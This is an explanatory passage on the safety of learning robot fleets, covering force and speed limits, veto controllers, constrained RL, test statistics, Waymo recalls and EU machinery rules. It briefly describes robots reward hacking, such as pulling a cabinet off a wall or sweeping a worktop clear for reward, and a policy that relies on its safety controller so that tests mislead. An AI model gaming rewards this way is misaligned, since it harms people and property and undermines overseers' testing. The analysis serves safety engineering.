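Robots sometimes find methods that nobody demonstrated. The QT-Opt arms learned to push objects into better positions, to probe them before choosing a grip, and to let go and try again when an object slipped. They earned a reward only when an object left the tray. Kalashnikov and colleagues had not programmed any of these tricks. The arms could discover them because even a clumsy grasp sometimes works. In another experiment, π∗0.6 learned to stop folding a T-shirt with its collar face down. It reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts,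 without new demonstrations or corrections.

These are new ways of reaching a goal that someone else chose. The preschoolers who stood the stuck beads on end did something similar. But no robot in these fleets did anything like the child who put the stickers back and walked the spiral again, and a robot that unpacked the phone to repeat the task would have failed the attempt.

A few physical robots have explored with curiosity or goals of their own. One was the arm with the learned goal space, trained by Laversanne-Finot and colleagues. In 2023, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak introduced ALAN, a robot that explored toy kitchens. It earned intrinsic reward for changing its surroundings and for actions whose effects it couldn't yet predict. It could then use what it had learned to reproduce a scene shown in a picture. Both experiments were small and took place in settings with few objects.

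Such robots could pool their novelty counts across a fleet, so that once one robot had opened a drawer many times, the others would have less reason to open the same kind. But curious robots would need more supervision than the ones that pack phones, because a robot rewarded for changing its surroundings can earn that reward by sweeping everything off the worktop.

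## Limiting harm while a robot fleet learns

Safety engineers protect people from dangerous machines by working out every movement a machine can make, fencing off the parts that could hurt someone, and fitting an emergency stop button. This works well for a press that makes the same movement all day. A robot that explores tries actions whose effects nobody knows in advance, so engineers can't list its movements beforehand.

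### What learning adds to the risk

If a robot is rewarded for opening drawers and one is stuck, it may pull harder or brace its other arm against the worktop. This may pull the cabinet off the wall, but the reward depends only on whether the drawer opens. Reward hacking in a video game only spoils a score, but a robot can cause physical damage because it may use the full force of its motors to earn a badly specified reward.

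The robots in a fleet also all run the same policy. If each monthly update has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes all 1,000 robots break a window, the fleet will break an average of 10 windows a month. A thousand separately trained robots, each with an independent 1% chance of breaking a window each month, would have the same average but would almost never break more than 25 in a month. The fleet would break none in most months, but about once every eight years it would break 1,000 at once. Attackers can also exploit this uniformity. In 2025, researchers disclosed a security flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree that could let an attack spread from one robot to another.

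A child explores under much safer conditions than a robot fleet. A two-year-old can't pull a cabinet off the wall, an adult is usually close by, and the child can pass on what it learns about stuck drawers to a few siblings at most. Gopnik's argument about protected childhood is mainly about what children would otherwise lose by exploring. For robots, it is just as relevant that a small child can do little harm to others. Children gain strength over many years while people correct them, whereas a robot has its full strength on the first day unless engineers limit it.

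### Limits on speed and force

The most dependable limits are those the policy can't change, such as weaker motors or a cap on speed in the robot's low-level software. A simple model of a collision shows how engineers can choose the cap. It treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring:

v_max = F_max / √(μ·k), where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H)

F_max is the largest acceptable force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_R and m_H are the moving masses of the robot and the person. The formula treats the body part as a spring and sets the collision energy, ½μv², equal to the energy the spring stores at F_max, which is F_max²/2k.

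For example, if the force limit on the chest is 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, the person weighs 40 kg and the arm has a moving mass of 10 kg, then μ is 8 kg and the arm may move at up to 0.63 metres a second. If the arm picks up a 10 kg load, the speed limit drops to 0.48 metres a second. The calculation assumes a blunt contact, so the speed limit doesn't protect the person if the robot is holding a kitchen knife.

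Cutting the power stops an arm bolted to a table, but it makes a robot balancing on two legs fall over. The top of a rigid 1.5-metre pole that tips over from upright hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.5) = 6.6 metres a second, about ten times the limit for the unloaded arm. A humanoid robot is not a rigid pole and may be able to lower itself in a controlled way, but only if it still has power and working software.

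### Vetoes and human intervention

Engineers can also put a separate controller, often called a *shield* or *safety filter*, between the policy and the motors. It checks each action the policy outputs and, if the action fails, substitutes a safe one, usually stopping. To prevent collisions, it checks whether the robot could still stop in time after taking the action.

A robot moving at 1 metre a second that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared takes 0.6 seconds to stop, travelling 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.25 metres while braking. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers another 0.96 metres in that time. The controller should therefore block any action that would leave the robot moving at 1 metre a second within 1.31 metres of the person, plus a margin for sensor errors.

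A veto complicates learning. If the policy proposes moving towards a person and the controller stops the robot, the record should show "stop" as the action. Otherwise the policy will learn that moving towards people has no bad effects. The policy may also come to rely on the controller. If it does, engineers can learn little about how the robot would behave without the controller from tests with it switched on.

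The controller can check distances, but much of the harm in a home depends on what objects are for. A robot can cause harm without hitting anyone, for example by leaving a towel on a hot hob or pouring bleach into a drinking glass. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether the models that control robots recognise such dangers, and drew some of its examples from hospital injury reports. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports a best result of 84.3% agreement with human judgement, from a model given written rules of behaviour. A controller that was wrong about one case in six would be a poor final safeguard. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a robot would cause harm, though, because everyday work contains a different mix of situations and judging a described action differs from carrying one out.

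People can take over when the controller fails, but they take time to react. In the one second a supervisor might need, the robot above travels another metre, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that self-driving cars ask remote operators for help in ambiguous situations, but that this is not always enough when conditions change abruptly on fast roads.

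Supervisors also have to divide their attention. If one person watches 20 robots and each needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need help at once about 26% of the time. Making the robots more reliable makes this less common, but it leaves the supervisor with nothing to do for long stretches, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events.

### Limits on expected cost

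*Constrained RL* trains the policy itself to avoid harm. The designer defines a cost c alongside the reward r, and the agent solves

maximise E[Σ γ^t·r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t·c_t] ≤ d

where d is the most expected cost the designer will accept. She doesn't have to decide how many clean racks a broken plate is worth, only how many broken plates she will tolerate.

The dishwashing robot is allowed to break an average of one plate a day. Its fast mode washes 10 racks a day and breaks 1.5 plates on average, while its normal mode washes 6 racks and breaks 0.5. If these are the only modes, the best permitted policy uses each on half the days, averaging 8 racks and 1 broken plate a day. The robot still averages more than the limit on fast days, and it might break five plates on any given day.

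This may be acceptable for plates. But if each injury counts as 1 toward a limit of 0.001 per robot per day, a fleet of 1,000 robots can injure one person a day on average and still stay within the limit. The limit also doesn't distinguish between injuries scattered over a year and the same number caused in one morning by a faulty update. Setting the limit, d, to zero would stop most robots from ever moving near people, just as strictly ranking safety above clean plates would.

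Some methods instead limit the average harm in the worst 1% of episodes. This does more to prevent rare disasters, but 10,000 episodes provide only 100 such examples, which don't include accidents that haven't happened yet.

The agent may also break the limit while it is still learning. A common method gives the cost a price, λ (lambda), and adjusts it during training. In the plate example, the robot maximises

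racks − λ·(plates − 1)

Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes each day by half the difference between the expected number of broken plates and the limit. Fast mode scores higher as long as λ is below 4. It exceeds the limit by 0.5 plates a day, so λ rises by 0.25 a day. The robot therefore works in fast mode for 16 days and breaks 24 plates on average, while the limit allows 16. The robot has to exceed the limit before λ rises enough to change its behaviour.

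*Constrained Policy Optimization*, a method that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each update so that the new policy should stay within the limit on harm or close to it, provided that harm is estimated accurately. When Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested the method on simulated robots in 2019, errors in the estimates led it to exceed the limit in most of their tasks.

A designer can reduce harm by penalizing near misses, such as coming within 30 centimetres of a person at speed. The robot then gets plenty of feedback without hurting anyone. But near misses are a proxy for harm, and a robot could learn to keep its distance from people while still endangering them by throwing things.

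### How much testing can show

Before releasing a policy, a developer might test it for 10,000 hours without an injury. If injuries happen at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). This falls to 5% when

r·T = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

With 95% confidence, the test rules out only injury rates above about 3 in 10,000 hours. A thousand robots that each work 2,000 hours a year work 2 million hours in total. At that injury rate, they would cause about 600 injuries a year.

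The true rate could be far below this upper bound. To lower the bound to one injury a year, the developer would need 6 million hours without an injury, which no developer can accumulate before release because it would take the entire fleet three years. A single injury during the original 10,000 hours would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the test conditions resemble those in which the robots will work. Ten thousand hours among trained staff are weak evidence of how a robot will behave in a home with a toddler. Hours from many robots also don't add variety if the robots all work in the same building, because robots that share a policy will all fail on the same unfamiliar object.

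Updates make the problem worse. If the fleet gets a new policy every week and works 50 weeks a year, each version accumulates at most 40,000 hours. A week without injuries only rules out rates above about three injuries a week, or 150 a year. Evidence from the old policy is still somewhat useful if the new one behaves almost identically, but engineers can't tell whether it does from the changes in the network's weights. They can keep some of their evidence by leaving the force limits and the veto controller unchanged, since testing hours on those parts carry over between versions.

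### Staged release, rollback and simulation

Developers can release an update to a few robots first, then to more each week if nothing goes wrong. The table gives the chance that a fault injures at least one person during each stage, assuming every robot works 40 hours.

| How often the fault causes an injury | 10 robots | 100 robots | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 hours | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
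| Once in 10,000 hours | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| Once in a million hours | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

A staged release is good at catching frequent faults, but a fault in the middle row will probably pass both small stages and then injure about four people in the first week of full release. Developers can improve their chances of catching it earlier by recording near misses, which are more common than injuries, as long as the same fault causes both.

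Once someone notices a fault, the developer can *roll back* the fleet to an earlier policy. This is quick if the robots are online, but it can't undo an injury, and it helps only if the earlier policy was safe. The earlier policy may have the same fault, unnoticed because no robot had met the situation that triggers it. It may also be wrong for new grippers or a rearranged kitchen. In these cases the developer has to restrict where the robots work or stop them altogether.

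Simulation can provide millions of hours of experience without putting anybody at risk. It is particularly useful for replaying recorded incidents to check that a new policy doesn't repeat them. But simulated people behave only as engineers have programmed them to, while real robots may meet a child who climbs on them. A million safe hours in simulation therefore bound the injury rate only for the simulated world.

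### When a whole fleet has the same fault

The best-documented fleet faults come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its cars run shared software, but news reports don't link the faults to RL or exploration, so they are evidence about fleets in general. A software recall usually means an update or a restriction, and the cars need not return to a workshop.

| Recall in 2026 | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
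|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Could slow down for a flooded high-speed road but fail to stop | Interim update and restrictions |
| June | Nearly 3,900 | Drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones | Updated software |
| November | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving; permanent fix still in development |
| November | 4,488 | Could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals | Update completed on 6 November |

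The flood recall shows that a company can correct a fleet it owns faster than any company could correct thousands of human drivers. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the first incident happened on 20 April and involved an empty car. Every vehicle had an interim update by the end of that day, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect.

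The construction-zone faults were harder to fix. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports more than a dozen incidents from early April, after which Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated its software. Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed where its cars could drive so that they would encounter fewer closures, but three days later three cars drove into a coned-off area. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 incidents. California still banned its cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

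Waymo's fix for how its cars behave around stopped school buses also seems to have fallen short. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that US regulators are investigating nearly 3,000 vehicles, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. The hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Regulators are separately investigating a car that struck a child near a school in January, causing minor injuries.

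The dispute over Figure AI, a humanoid robot maker, is about what happened before release. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns. He also claims that impact tests on one model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

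Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company "gutted" a safety plan it had presented to investors. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false. Reports of the gash's depth range from a quarter of an inch to three-quarters. The allegations remain unproven, but an outside assessor would need to see evidence like the impact tests he describes.

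### Rules for machines that change after sale

ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes the main safety standards for robots. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 10218:2025 has one part on industrial robots and another on their installation. The 2025 edition incorporated earlier guidance on force limits for robots that work beside people and added cybersecurity requirements. The standard relies on a risk assessment of a particular application, so the assessment may no longer apply if the robot learns a new task. BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around.

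The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would fill part of that gap. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright. It was at the committee stage in mid-2026. A second part will cover how companies deploy these robots. The German standards body DIN lists a planned European version.

The draft of ISO 25785-1 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid robot in a home. For homes, it refers to standards such as ISO 13482. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft revision of ISO 13482, was still unpublished in the spring of 2026. The scope of ISO 25785-1 covers intended use and foreseeable misuse but doesn't mention learning.

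The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) deals with learning directly. This law on machinery applies from January 2027 and uses the phrase "self-evolving behaviour". For machines that have it and work with some autonomy, it includes these requirements:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, as part of the machine's intended evolution.
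- The control system must not let the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space".
- The machine must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the manufacturer must keep the data available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

The law forbids any machine from changing its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly includes the learning phase. Most machines must also have an emergency stop that creates no additional risks, which is hard to achieve with a two-legged robot. Designers must also avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, which is a reason not to rely on one person to watch 20 robots.

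These rules let a robot practice a fixed task but leave very little room for invented goals. A robot that set itself the goal of building a tower out of plates would be outside its task unless the manufacturer had defined that task very broadly. The manufacturer would have to assess the risks of everything a broad definition covered.

The law is strictest when the safety system itself learns. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour among the products that need third-party assessment. A veto controller that learned from experience could need this assessment, but a learning policy under a fixed controller might not. Developers therefore have a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep the controller fixed.

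The law is less clear about updates. A "substantial modification" is, roughly, a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or raises a risk, and that requires new protective measures. A company that announces weekly retraining from the start has arguably planned every update. If an update then produces dangerous behaviour that nobody could have foreseen, it may not count as a substantial modification, and the original risk assessment may not cover it either. The other safety requirements would still apply. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects that anyone else who modifies the machine will have to assess the risk themselves.

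Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the law gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour and warns that the term may cover more systems than many engineers assume. A typical fleet is a borderline case because each robot runs a fixed policy between updates while a central computer retrains that policy.

The law also excludes road vehicles such as robotaxis, and machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories. Many experimental fleets would probably qualify as research machines, so the strictest rules may not apply while robots are exploring the most.

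### The case for learning under supervision

Developers argue that robots can become safe only by working in real places while people supervise them. No laboratory contains everything that people leave lying about, as Herzog and colleagues found with their office robots. Testing also takes millions of hours, which only a working fleet can accumulate. Once one robot has encountered a new danger, an update can protect all the others, whereas each child has to learn separately that stoves can burn them.

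Delaying deployment can also lead to more deaths if the machines are safer than the people they replace. Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the company's figure is even roughly right, keeping the cars off the road until they could handle every closed lane would probably have led to more injuries. But the figure compares the cars with average human driving, so it can't show that a new update is safe. Household robots have no equivalent figure, and the alternative to using one is often a person loading a dishwasher at almost no risk.

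The argument depends on supervision being real and mistakes being small enough to learn from. It is convincing for a light, slow arm with a fixed veto controller and a person within reach of the stop button, but much weaker for a thousand heavy robots in homes, with remote supervisors and a new policy every week. People in those homes would bear the risk, including children and visitors who never agreed to take part. A developer could start with the first kind of deployment and increase the robots' strength, speed and freedom only as evidence accumulates, much as parents gradually give a child more freedom, but a company under pressure to sell robots has a reason to move faster.
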